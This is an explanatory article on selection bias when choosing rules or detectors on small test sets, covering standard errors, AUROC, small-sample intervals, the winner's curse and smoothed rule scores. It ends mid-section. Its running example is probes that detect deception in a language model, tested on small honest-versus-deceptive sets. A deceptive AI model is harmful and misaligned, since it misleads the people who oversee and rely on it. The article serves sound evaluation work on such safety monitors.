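# Selection bias when choosing among candidate rules or detectors on small test sets

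## What a small test set can tell about one rule or detector

Selection bias among candidate rules or detectors is the error that arises when someone scores many candidates on the same few labelled examples and keeps the best scorer. The winner's score tends to overstate how well it will do on new examples, and a better candidate may have lost to it. The problem is old in data mining, where a program can produce thousands of if–then rules from one table. It also matters in AI safety, where researchers compare detectors of deception and other unsafe behaviour on test sets that sometimes hold only a few dozen examples. The size of the error depends on how far a single candidate's score can differ by chance from its true performance, which we can estimate with elementary statistics when we consider one candidate alone.

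### Rules, detectors and their scores

A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, predict this class". *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz, 2012) uses a table of 18 people that lists their education, marital status and sex, whether they have children, and what kind of car they drive. One rule predicts a family car for anyone with children. Eight of the 18 people have children, so the rule's coverage, the number of examples to which it applies, is eight. (Papers on association rules call this the support of the rule's body.) Two of the eight drive a family car, so the rule's confidence, the share of covered examples in this data that it gets right, is 2/8, or 0.25. This is not the same as a confidence interval. Adding the condition "married" leaves four people and a confidence of 0.5. Adding "male" as well leaves two people, both with family cars, and a confidence of 1.

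We want to know the rule's true accuracy, the probability that it is right on a new example from the same source. Confidence only estimates this, and for the last rule that estimate is based on two people. Fürnkranz illustrates the effect of sample size by comparing a rule that is right on the single example it covers with one that is right on all 99 of its examples. Both have a confidence of 1. If each rule then covers one more example and gets it wrong, the first rule's confidence falls to 0.5 and the second's to 0.99.

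Here, a detector is a classifier that flags unsafe behaviour in an AI system. It usually gives each example a suspicion score, and its user sets a threshold above which the score raises an alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of unsafe examples that the detector flags at that threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe examples that it flags. Suppose a test set holds 25 unsafe and 25 safe examples, and the detector flags 20 of the unsafe ones and 5 of the safe ones. Its true-positive rate is 0.80, its false-positive rate is 0.20, and its accuracy, the share of all 50 examples that it classifies correctly, is 0.80. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it, so neither rate means much without its threshold.

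The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random unsafe example above a random safe one. Uninformative scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

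### The standard error of an accuracy

Take a candidate with true accuracy p and a test set of n examples, drawn independently from the source on which the candidate will be used. Write 1 for each example it gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong. Each of these numbers has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, so the count of right answers has variance np(1 − p). The observed accuracy is that count divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed accuracy and the true one:

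SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a candidate with a true accuracy of 0.80, the standard error is 0.057 on 50 examples and 0.033 on 150. If n is large enough for the normal approximation to hold, about 95 percent of observed scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. That range is 0.69 to 0.91 on 50 examples and 0.74 to 0.86 on 150. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples, and reducing it to 0.01 at this accuracy takes 1,600 examples in total.

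The n in the formula is often smaller than the test set. For a rule, n is the coverage, which is the number of rows the rule applies to. A rule that applies to five rows has n = 5, even if the table has ten thousand rows. For a true-positive rate, n is the number of unsafe examples. With 25 unsafe and 25 safe examples, a true-positive rate of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.08, while an accuracy of 0.80 on all 50 has a standard error of 0.057.

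### The standard error of an AUROC

An AUROC needs its own formula because it is an average over pairs. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derived it for radiology, where the two classes are diseased and healthy patients. In one example, a single reader rated 109 CT images, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale of suspicion. Pairing each abnormal image with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs. A pair scores one point if the abnormal image has the higher rating and half a point if the ratings tie. The AUROC is the average score, 0.893.

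Those pairs are far from independent, because every image takes part in dozens of them. One unusually misleading normal image spoils many comparisons at once. Hanley and McNeil account for the overlap with two further probabilities. Translated to detectors, Q₁ is the chance that two random unsafe examples both outscore one random safe example, and Q₂ is the chance that one random unsafe example outscores two random safe ones. With A for the true AUROC, m unsafe examples and k safe ones, the standard error is

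SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (k − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mk) )

Q₁ and Q₂ depend on how the scores are distributed. If both classes have exponentially distributed scores, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), so A and the two class sizes are enough to compute the error.

For an AUROC of 0.80 with 25 unsafe and 25 safe examples, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.16, 0.64 and 1.71. Their sum divided by 625 is 0.0040, so the standard error is 0.063. If the 625 pairs were independent observations, the standard error would be 0.016. With a test set of this size, an AUROC of 0.80 has an uncertainty of roughly plus or minus 0.12.

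The balance between the classes also matters. By the same formula, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.045 with 50 unsafe and 50 safe examples, but 0.086 with 10 unsafe and 90 safe. Adding safe examples, which are usually easy to collect, only partly makes up for a shortage of unsafe ones.

It is less clear how far to trust the shortcut for Q₁ and Q₂. Hanley and McNeil compared exponential scores with Gaussian and gamma-distributed ones and found that, for areas of 0.80 or more, the exponential version gave slightly larger standard errors, which is safer. But Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, warns that sample-size plans for an AUROC are very sensitive to the variance assumed. The figure of 0.063 is best read as a good approximation.

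In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes, which are detectors that read a language model's internal activations, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of their deception test sets holds 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples. On this set, one probe had an AUROC of 0.818, with a 95 percent interval from 0.70 to 0.93. They computed the interval by bootstrap, resampling the test examples with replacement many times and recomputing the AUROC each time. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.058 for this case, which produces the same interval to two decimals.

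Both calculations apply only to examples from the same source as the test set. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.554 on a set of 742 role-playing examples, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.60, entirely below the interval from the smaller set. Chance in drawing the examples is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The two sets pose different problems, because in the smaller one the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the instructions before them differ, while in the role-playing set the answers themselves differ.

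### Intervals for few examples and near-perfect scores

The usual 95 percent interval for an accuracy is the observed value plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the observed value replacing p in the standard error formula. This normal or Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. It can be badly wrong when there are few observations. If a rule is right on 5 of 5 covered examples, its estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/5) = 0, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 and shows no uncertainty. If a rule is right on 4 of 5, the upper limit is 1.15, although accuracy cannot exceed 1.

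This happens with ordinary samples too. A detector with a true accuracy of 0.95 gets ten out of ten right 60 percent of the time, and each time the interval has zero width and misses the true value.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, fixes this fault by using the standard error at each possible value of the true accuracy. It includes every value whose distance from the observed score is at most 1.96 times the standard error at that value. For a score of 5 of 5, the interval includes a true accuracy p if 1 − p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/5). Squaring and rearranging gives p ≥ 5/(5 + 1.96²), or 0.566, so the interval runs from 0.566 to 1.

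The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. It excludes a low value of p if a candidate with that accuracy would match or beat the observed score less than 2.5 percent of the time. It excludes a high value if such a candidate would score as low as observed, or lower, less than 2.5 percent of the time. A candidate with true accuracy p gets 5 of 5 with probability p⁵. Setting p⁵ = 0.025 gives p = 0.478, so the interval for a score of 5 of 5 runs from 0.478 to 1.

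| Observed | Normal interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.57 to 1.00 | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.45 to 1.15 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.28 to 0.99 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.69 to 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.66 to 0.90 |

The three calculations nearly agree for a rule that gets 40 of 50 cases right. If a rule gets 5 of 5 right, its true accuracy could still be only a little above 50%, or slightly below 50% by the stricter calculation.

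Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how such intervals perform at the sizes common in evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 test sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and repeated the simulation five times. They then counted how often several kinds of interval contained the true accuracy. Normal and bootstrap intervals did so less often than their stated rate. Even with 100 examples, the 95 percent normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Wilson's interval did well, as did a Bayesian interval that initially assumes all accuracies are equally likely. Clopper–Pearson intervals tended to be too wide.

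The Bayesian interval had an advantage in this test because its starting assumption matched the way the simulation drew the accuracies. When Bowyer and colleagues removed that match, the Bayesian interval still generally did no worse than the normal interval. Their findings for Wilson's interval also agree with those of Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), who called the normal interval's behaviour chaotic in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, rejected the textbook rules about when it is safe, and recommended Wilson's interval or a related Bayesian interval for small n. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95 percent coverage, which may justify its extra width where overrating a detector would have serious consequences.

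The AUROC has the same problem near 1. An AUROC of 0.95 on 25 unsafe and 25 safe examples has a standard error of 0.032, and the symmetric interval reaches 1.01. Hanley and McNeil advised an asymmetric interval for such cases. The bootstrap does not help with a perfect score, because every resample of a perfectly separated set is also perfectly separated. Three of the probes that Bajwa and Poesio trained ranked every deceptive example above every honest one on the held-out part of their own deception data, and all three got a bootstrap interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

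All these formulas also assume independent examples. Test sets for language models often break that assumption, for instance by including several questions about the same passage. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such clusters and found that, with little data, the normal interval was too narrow even after the standard correction for clustering. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave accurate intervals at every size. Detector test sets have clusters too. The 54 examples in Bajwa and Poesio's smaller deception set come from 27 scenarios, each in an honest and a deceptive version, so treating all 54 as independent is a simplification.

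### Choosing and reporting

A selection set, which machine-learning texts usually call a validation set, is a set of labelled examples used to choose among candidates. A test set is used only to report how well the chosen candidate does. When labelled examples are scarce, it is tempting to use the same ones for both purposes.

Fürnkranz uses an extreme case to show why a score on training examples does not reliably predict performance on new ones. A program could write one rule for each positive training example, listing all of that example's attributes as conditions, and call everything else negative. Unless the examples contradict each other, these rules would classify all the training data correctly, but they would miss every new positive example that did not exactly match an old one. In his car table, a more sensible set of rules correctly classifies 17 of the 18 training examples (94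 percent) and 5 of the 6 test examples (83 percent). A drop is expected, but six test examples are too few to establish it, because Wilson's interval for 5 of 6 runs from 0.44 to 0.97.

Bajwa and Poesio separated selection from evaluation when they chose which of the model's 32 layers a probe would read. They picked the layer by its AUROC on the training data, so the choice could not inflate the results on the evaluation sets. A suitable 95 percent confidence interval has its stated coverage for a probe fixed this way before anyone looks at its test scores. But if someone compares the five deception probes on the 54 examples and keeps the top scorer, the winner's interval no longer has that coverage, because the same examples were used to select it.

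## Why the best-scoring of many candidates is overrated

The top candidate's score is biased upwards, because luck on the test examples partly determines which candidate scores highest. This bias comes from taking the maximum, so it arises even when every individual score is unbiased.

### The maximum of unbiased scores

Suppose there are K candidates, and candidate i has true score θᵢ. Its observed score is

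Xᵢ = θᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is noise that averages zero over repeated test sets. Each Xᵢ is therefore right on average, but the largest of them is not. The reason is Jensen's inequality: for a convex function f, the average of f(X) is at least f applied to the average of X. The maximum of a list of numbers is a convex function of the list, so

E[max Xᵢ] ≥ max E[Xᵢ] = max θᵢ

For example, suppose two detectors both have a true accuracy of 0.80. They score 0.84 and 0.76 on one test set, and 0.76 and 0.84 on another. Each detector averages 0.80, but the top score is 0.84 both times.

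Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a more elementary proof. The winner has the highest score, so its score is never below that of the truly best candidate. Over many test sets, the truly best candidate's score averages out to its true score. The winner's average score is therefore at least the best true score, which the winner's own true score cannot exceed. The winner's score is unbiased only if the truly best candidate gets the top score on every test set.

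Optimism is the expected amount by which the winner's observed score exceeds its true score. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) applies Jensen's inequality to decisions chosen for their low average loss on a sample, and relates the bias to overfitting, in which a model fits chance features of its training data. Choosing among finished detectors is a mild form of overfitting, because the choice adapts to the test examples even though the detectors don't change.

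### Twenty equally good detectors

Suppose 20 detectors all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and we test each on 50 examples. The standard error of each score is 0.057. Assume for now that the detectors' errors are independent.

A single detector of this kind gets 45 or more of the 50 examples right about 4.8 percent of the time. The chance that all 20 detectors score below 45 is 0.952²⁰, or 0.37, so at least one reaches 45 with probability 0.63. A score that would be unusual for one detector is therefore likely for the best of 20.

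The same reasoning gives the average top score. If F(v) is the probability that one score is at most v, the probability that all K scores are at most v is F(v) raised to the power K. This is the distribution of the maximum, and its mean for 20 standard normal variables is 1.87. The expected top score is then

0.80 + 1.87 × 0.0566 = 0.906

The normal approximation slightly exaggerates the effect because, at an accuracy of 0.80, the distribution of scores has a shorter tail above its mean than below it. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.899. By either calculation, the winner appears to be right about 90 percent of the time when its true accuracy is 80 percent.

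The winner's confidence interval is misleading too. For a score of 46 out of 50, Wilson's 95 percent interval runs from 0.81 to 0.97, which excludes the true accuracy of 0.80. A single detector with that accuracy scores this high about 2 percent of the time, but the best of 20 does so 31 percent of the time. This is why Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, call standard measures of uncertainty invalid for a winner.

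### Number of candidates, test size and shared errors

When the candidates are equally good, optimism is the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. This multiplier is 0.56 for 2 candidates, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. It grows more slowly as K increases and stays below √(2 ln K). The following figures use the normal approximation for detectors with a true accuracy of 0.80 and independent errors.

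| Candidates | Optimism, 50 examples | Optimism, 200 examples | Optimism, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.066 | 0.033 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.106 | 0.053 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.142 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

The first few candidates cause most of the optimism. On 50 examples, going from one candidate to five adds 0.066, while going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.036. Optimism shrinks with the standard error as the test set grows, but reducing it to 0.02 with 20 candidates would take about 1,400 examples.

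It is easy to end up with many candidates. The language model that Bajwa and Poesio studied has 32 layers, so training one probe per layer would produce 32 candidates. If all 32 had a true accuracy of 0.80 and made independent errors, the probe that scored best on 50 test examples would, on average, score about 0.117 above its true accuracy. But probes on neighbouring layers probably make many of the same mistakes, which would reduce this bias.

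To see by how much, suppose that every pair of detectors has errors with correlation r. We can then split each detector's noise into a part that all the detectors share and a part of its own:

εᵢ = σ(√r Z + √(1 − r) ηᵢ)

Here σ is the standard error, and Z and the ηᵢ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Z might reflect unusually easy examples in the test set. It shifts every score equally and averages zero over test sets, so the choice of winner depends only on the detectors' own parts, which have standard deviation σ√(1 − r). Optimism is therefore multiplied by √(1 − r). In the example of 20 detectors, r = 0.8 reduces it from 0.106 to 0.047, and the expected top score falls from 0.906 to 0.847.

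A correlation of 0.8 between two detectors' errors is high. If both have accuracy 0.80, one is right and the other wrong on only about 3 of the 50 examples on average, compared with 16 if their errors were independent. Variants of one probe may have errors this correlated, but a probe and a detector that reads only the model's text may not.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler 2006, excerpted by Ben-Haim) illustrates the effect with two equally good alternatives. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the larger estimate is too high on average. If the errors always have the same sign, the larger estimate is too high only half the time, and the bias disappears. If they always had opposite signs, the larger estimate would always be too high.

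Correlation between the detectors' scores reduces the average bias but doesn't remove the uncertainty from the error they share. At r = 0.8, this shared error has a standard deviation of 0.051 on 50 examples, so one lucky test set can still make all 20 detectors look better than they are.

### When true accuracies differ

When all the detectors are equally good, it does no harm to choose the one with the best score. In practice some are better than others, and we can ask whether the test identifies them. Suppose that, as before, there are 20 detectors with independent errors and 50 test examples, but the true accuracies now vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03.

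The variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true accuracies plus the variance of the noise, or 0.0009 + 0.0032 = 0.0041. The standard deviation is therefore 0.064, and the expected top score is 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.064 = 0.920.

Only part of the winner's 0.120 lead over the average reflects higher true accuracy. If the true accuracies and the noise are both normally distributed, the expected fraction is the variance of the true accuracies divided by the total variance, 0.0009/0.0041, or 22 percent. The winner's expected true accuracy is therefore 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.120, or 0.826. The candidate with the highest true accuracy among the 20 has an expected true accuracy of 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.03, or 0.856.

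We can calculate two kinds of error from these three numbers. Optimism, the error in the reported score, is 0.920 − 0.826, or about 0.09. Selection loss, the error in the choice, is the best candidate's true score minus the chosen candidate's, which is 0.856 − 0.826, or 0.03. A fresh test set would give an unbiased score for the chosen detector, but that detector would still be 0.03 worse than the best candidate.

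Choosing by score is still worthwhile. The winner has an expected accuracy of 0.826, compared with 0.80 for a detector picked at random. That gain is a little under half of what a perfect choice would bring.

The table shows how the two errors respond when one condition changes at a time. The baseline is 20 detectors, 50 examples, independent errors and a spread (the standard deviation of the true accuracies) of 0.03.

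| Change | Winner's score | Winner's true accuracy | Best true accuracy | Optimism | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 | 0.826 | 0.856 | 0.093 | 0.030 |
| Spread of 0 | 0.906 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.106 | 0 |
| Spread of 0.06 | 0.954 | 0.882 | 0.912 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| 200 examples | 0.877 | 0.841 | 0.856 | 0.036 | 0.015 |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 0.873 | 0.843 | 0.856 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
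| 100 candidates | 0.961 | 0.835 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.040 |

Optimism falls as the spread increases, because the winner depends more on real differences between the detectors. Zrnic and Fithian likewise describe the upward bias as worst when many candidates compete closely. Selection loss, by contrast, is zero when the detectors are equally good, rises to a maximum of about 0.032 at a spread near 0.044, and then falls. A wrong choice loses little performance when the detectors are nearly equal, and a large loss becomes unlikely when they are far apart.

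More examples reduce both errors. Positive correlation between the detectors' scores also reduces them, since an example that is equally hard for every detector does not distort the comparison. This is a reason to test all candidates on the same examples, even if each could have its own set.

With 100 candidates (last row), the winner's score is more inflated than with 20, but the winner is also slightly better, at 0.835 against 0.826. The wider search helps here because the additional candidates come from a pool of the same quality.

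Adding weaker candidates can make the choice worse. Suppose we have one detector with a true accuracy of 0.85 and add 19 with a true accuracy of 0.80. If we test all 20 on 50 examples and their errors are independent, the better detector scores highest only about one time in five. On average, the chosen detector's true accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.81, while its reported score rises.

### Regression to the mean

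The calculation of the winner's true accuracy is an instance of regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a less extreme one. If μ is the average true accuracy in the pool, τ the spread and σ the standard error, then

E[θᵢ | Xᵢ] = μ + (τ²/(τ² + σ²)) × (Xᵢ − μ)

The fraction is 0.22 in the example with a spread of 0.03, so a detector that scores 0.92 has an expected true accuracy of 0.826. A detector that scores 0.68 has an expected true accuracy of 0.774, so it is probably better than its score suggests. We don't see this upward correction in practice because we keep only the top scorer, which tends to do worse when retested, and never retest the unlucky detectors.

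The formula does not include the number of candidates. If we know the pool's average and spread, a detector that scores 0.92 has an expected true accuracy of 0.826 whether we tested one detector or 20. Testing more detectors makes a score that high more likely, which increases the average gap between the best detector's score and its true accuracy. In practice, we seldom know the pool's average and spread and have to estimate them from the candidates' own scores, which is the basis of the Bayesian remedy.

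When every candidate has the same standard error and comes from the same pool, the formula pulls all the scores towards μ by the same proportion, so the top scorer stays the same. In this case, allowing for regression to the mean corrects the reported score but does not change the selection loss.

Jensen's inequality is more general in one respect, because it holds for any fixed list of true accuracies and any unbiased noise, without requiring a pool. Regression to the mean describes what happens on average across a pool, and its simple linear form depends on the normal model.

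### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Something chosen for its high estimate tends to do worse than the estimate, an effect called the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces the idea to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Companies were bidding for drilling rights on tracts whose oil reserves were unknown. Suppose a tract is worth the same to every bidder and the companies' estimates of its value are right on average. Companies with high estimates tend to bid more, so the winner is often the one whose experts overestimated most.

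Companies bidding on the same tract are like equally good candidates, because the tract has one true value and their estimates differ only in noise. The number of bidders matters for the same reason as the number of detectors. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company might feel fine about winning a tract against two or three others, but should feel "Ill" after winning against 50.

Capen recalled in AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that his company's interest began with an apparent success in the early 1960s. It won virtually every lease it bid on at a Gulf of Mexico sale, and the cost strained its budget for a couple of years. Its researchers later simulated the bidding process and developed a strategy of bidding about 30 percent of the estimated value, depending on competition and uncertainty.

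Thaler distinguishes a winner who loses money from one who profits less than expected. The milder version corresponds to optimism, since it requires only that the estimate was too high. An experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson shows the effect more clearly than oil leases can, because the true value was known. In 48 auctions, business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so selecting the highest bid more than offset the tendency to guess too low.

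The field evidence is harder to interpret. Capen, Clapp and Campbell reported that investment in the Gulf had returned less since 1950 than the local credit union. According to Thaler, a later study of 1,223 Gulf leases found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another analysis of the same sales found that the companies would have made profits under different assumptions about prices and discount rates, but it still concluded that 12 of 18 firms or groups of firms would have earned more by bidding less. Low returns fit the winner's curse, but excessive optimism about how much oil there was could also explain them.

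Smith and Winkler studied a decision maker who estimates the values of many alternatives and chooses the one with the highest estimate, which is the same problem as choosing a detector by its test score. The chosen alternative tends to be worth less than its estimate, and they called this disappointment the optimizer's curse. In their simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 standard deviations above the true value.

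They then moved the true values apart, to −Δ, 0 and Δ. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces the disappointment figures in the 2006 article, which were wrong because of a simulation error. All values in the table except the probabilities are in standard deviations of the noise.

| Gap Δ | Probability of choosing the best | Disappointment, 2006 article | Disappointment, corrected |
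|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Based on the corrected figures, the winner's curse fades much more slowly than the article had suggested as the gaps between the candidates' true accuracies grow. For example, three detectors tested on 50 examples are roughly one standard error apart if their true accuracies are 0.74, 0.80 and 0.86. The best detector gets the highest score 73 percent of the time, but the winner's score is still about 0.03 too high on average.

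The size of the discrepancy also suggests that the 2006 figures come from mistakenly subtracting the best alternative's true value instead of the chosen one's. At a gap of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.22. The chosen alternative's true value averages only about 0.68, because the best alternative is not always chosen, so the disappointment is about 0.54. Subtracting the best alternative's true value of 1 gives only 0.22, which leaves out the selection loss of 0.32.

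In these examples, every candidate's score is about equally noisy. In a search over rules, though, rules that cover few cases have noisier scores, so they get more than their share of the highest scores.

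## Ranking rules by raw confidence or by smoothed accuracy

Smoothing is the usual way to offset the advantage of narrow rules, which cover few examples. It pulls their scores further towards a prior value than those of wide rules. This always changes the reported score but affects which rule ranks first only in some searches.

### How a rule search works

Most rule learners build a set of rules one at a time. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2010) describe a typical procedure in *On the Quest for Optimal Rule Learning Heuristics*. The program starts with an empty rule, which has no conditions and therefore covers every example. It tries adding each possible condition, scores each resulting rule on the training data and keeps the best. It repeats this with the rule it kept until no conditions are left to add. It then selects the best-scoring rule from all the steps, which need not be the last. If this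 rule is right more often than wrong, the program accepts it, removes the examples it covers and starts again on the rest.

Hill-climbing keeps only one partial rule at each step of the search, while beam search keeps several. The number kept is the beam width, which defaults to five in CN2, a widely used rule learner from around 1990.

Even a small table produces many candidates. Ten yes/no attributes give 20 possible first conditions. If the program keeps five partial rules at each step, it scores up to 90 rules with two conditions, 80 with three, and so on, for a total of up to 470 before it accepts its first rule. An exhaustive search would score all 59,048 possible rules. Later rounds have fewer examples because the program has removed those that earlier rules cover.

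The same score usually determines both which partial rules the program extends and which finished rule it accepts.

### Why narrow rules win on raw confidence

Suppose a search scores 1,000 rules that are no better than a coin flip, and each covers 5 examples. Each rule has a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of getting all five right, so we would expect about 31 perfect scores. The expected number falls to about 1 if each rule covers 10 examples, and to about 0.001 if each covers 20.

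A useful rule that covers 100 examples and has a true accuracy of 0.80 will usually have a confidence between 0.72 and 0.88. Its chance of a perfect score is about 2 in 10 billion, so if it is added to the candidates, a ranking by raw confidence puts all 31 lucky rules above it.

The search produces narrow rules because adding a condition can reduce a rule's coverage but never increase it, as in Fürnkranz's car table. With enough attributes, a program can often reach a confidence of 1 by adding conditions until only a few examples remain, all of the same class. Janssen and Fürnkranz note that raw confidence ranks all perfect rules equally, whether they cover two examples or two hundred.

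### Minimum coverage

The crudest remedy is to reject every rule with coverage below a threshold. Azevedo and Jorge (2007), in *Comparing Rule Measures for Predictive Association Rules*, set the threshold at 1 percent of the data or 10 training examples for nearly all their data sets.

A threshold of 10 eliminates the 31 lucky rules in the example. But it discards a rule that covers 9 examples and treats the score of one that covers 10 as if it were as reliable as that of a rule covering 10,000. Lucky rules can also pass the threshold if there are enough candidates. Among 15,000 coin-flip rules that cover 10 examples each, about 15 have a perfect score.

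A high threshold can also exclude real patterns that apply to only a few cases. Janssen and Fürnkranz point to a 1989 finding, known as the small disjuncts problem, that narrow rules cause a large share of a rule set's errors, but that removing them also makes the rule set less accurate.

### Laplace accuracy and the m-estimate

Smoothing replaces the cut-off with a gradual correction. The simplest version, Laplace accuracy, starts from the assumption that every true accuracy θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If a rule is right on s of the n examples it covers, the probability of that result is proportional to θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The rule's expected accuracy is the average of θ, weighted by this probability:

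∫ θˢ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dθ / ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dθ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ over this range is a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. Substituting and cancelling gives

Laplace accuracy = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the confidence the rule would have if it covered two more examples, one right and one wrong. A rule that covers nothing gets 0.5, and a rule that is right on its only example gets 0.67 instead of 1. The formula is for two classes, and for C classes *Probability Estimation and Aggregation for Rule Learning* (Sulzmann and Fürnkranz, 2010) gives (s + 1)/(n + C), which adds one imaginary example of each class.

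The m-estimate, which Cestnik proposed for machine learning in 1990, lets the user choose the prior value p₀ and the number m of imaginary examples:

m-estimate = (s + m p₀)/(n + m)

Usually p₀ is the share of the training examples that belong to the class the rule predicts. With m = 2 and p₀ = 0.5, the formula gives Laplace accuracy, and with m = 0 it gives raw confidence. We can also write it as a weighted average:

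m-estimate = n/(n + m) × confidence + m/(n + m) × p₀

The accuracy estimate for a rule that covers m examples therefore moves halfway to the prior value. The weight n/(n + m) has the same role as the fraction in the formula for regression to the mean, except that it depends on each rule's coverage.

The m-estimate also follows from the Bayesian calculation used for Laplace accuracy if the prior distribution of θ is proportional to θ^(mp₀ − 1) × (1 − θ)^(m(1 − p₀) − 1). This prior has mean p₀ and standard deviation √(p₀(1 − p₀)/(m + 1)). At p₀ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.29 for m = 2, 0.11 for m = 20 and 0.07 for m = 50. Choosing m therefore means assuming how much the candidates' true accuracies differ. A large m is appropriate if most rules have true accuracies close to p₀.

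We can now compare a rule that gets 5 of 5 right with one that gets 80 of 100 right, using p₀ = 0.5.

| m | Score for 5 of 5 | Score for 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw confidence) | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 2 (Laplace) | 0.857 | 0.794 |
| 3.6 | 0.791 | 0.790 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.773 |
| 50 | 0.545 | 0.700 |

Laplace accuracy reduces the gap but still puts the narrow rule first. The scores are equal when

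(5 + 0.5m)/(5 + m) = (80 + 0.5m)/(100 + m)

Multiplying out gives 100 = 27.5m, so the order flips once m exceeds about 3.6.

The crossing point rises with the class's prior, from about 2.2 for a class that makes up 30 percent of the data to about 11.8 for one that makes up 70 percent. If the class makes up 80 percent, no value of m puts the wide rule first, because a confidence of 0.80 is then no better than always predicting that class.

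Whether the order should flip depends on where the rules come from. If the 5-of-5 rule is one of the 31 lucky ones, its true accuracy is 0.5. In a pool where many narrow rules are nearly perfect, it could well be the better choice. Laplace accuracy and the m-estimate use a prior fixed in advance, whereas a method by Tobias Scheffer estimates the prior from the candidates.

### Ranking by a lower confidence bound

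Another approach is to rank rules by the lower end of a confidence interval. Wilson's 95 percent interval starts at 0.57 for a rule that is right on 5 of 5 cases and at 0.71 for one that is right on 80 of 100, so the wider rule ranks first. The stricter Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 0.48 and 0.71.

This method resembles smoothing, because the midpoint of Wilson's interval, (s + 1.92)/(n + 3.84), is an m-estimate with p₀ = 0.5 and m = 3.84. The midpoints are almost equal, at 0.783 for the narrow rule (5 of 5) and 0.789 for the wide one (80 of 100). The difference in rank comes mainly from the half-width of the interval, which is 0.22 for the narrow rule and 0.08 for the wide one.

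That extra penalty makes sense when accepting a bad rule is worse than missing a good one. If the only aim is the highest average accuracy and the prior is right, the rule with the highest expected accuracy is the best choice, and deducting more for uncertainty can only make the choice worse. In practice the prior is often a guess, and ranking by a lower bound doesn't require one.

The lower bound also removes much of the advantage of lucky narrow rules. Among 1,000 coin-flip rules that cover 100 examples each, the best gets about 66 right. Its lower bound is 0.56, almost the same as that of a coin-flip rule that gets 5 of 5 right, although their confidences are 0.66 and 1. Both bounds are still above the true accuracy of 0.5, so a lower bound can help rank rules but is not a safe figure to report for the winner.

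### When smoothing leaves the order unchanged

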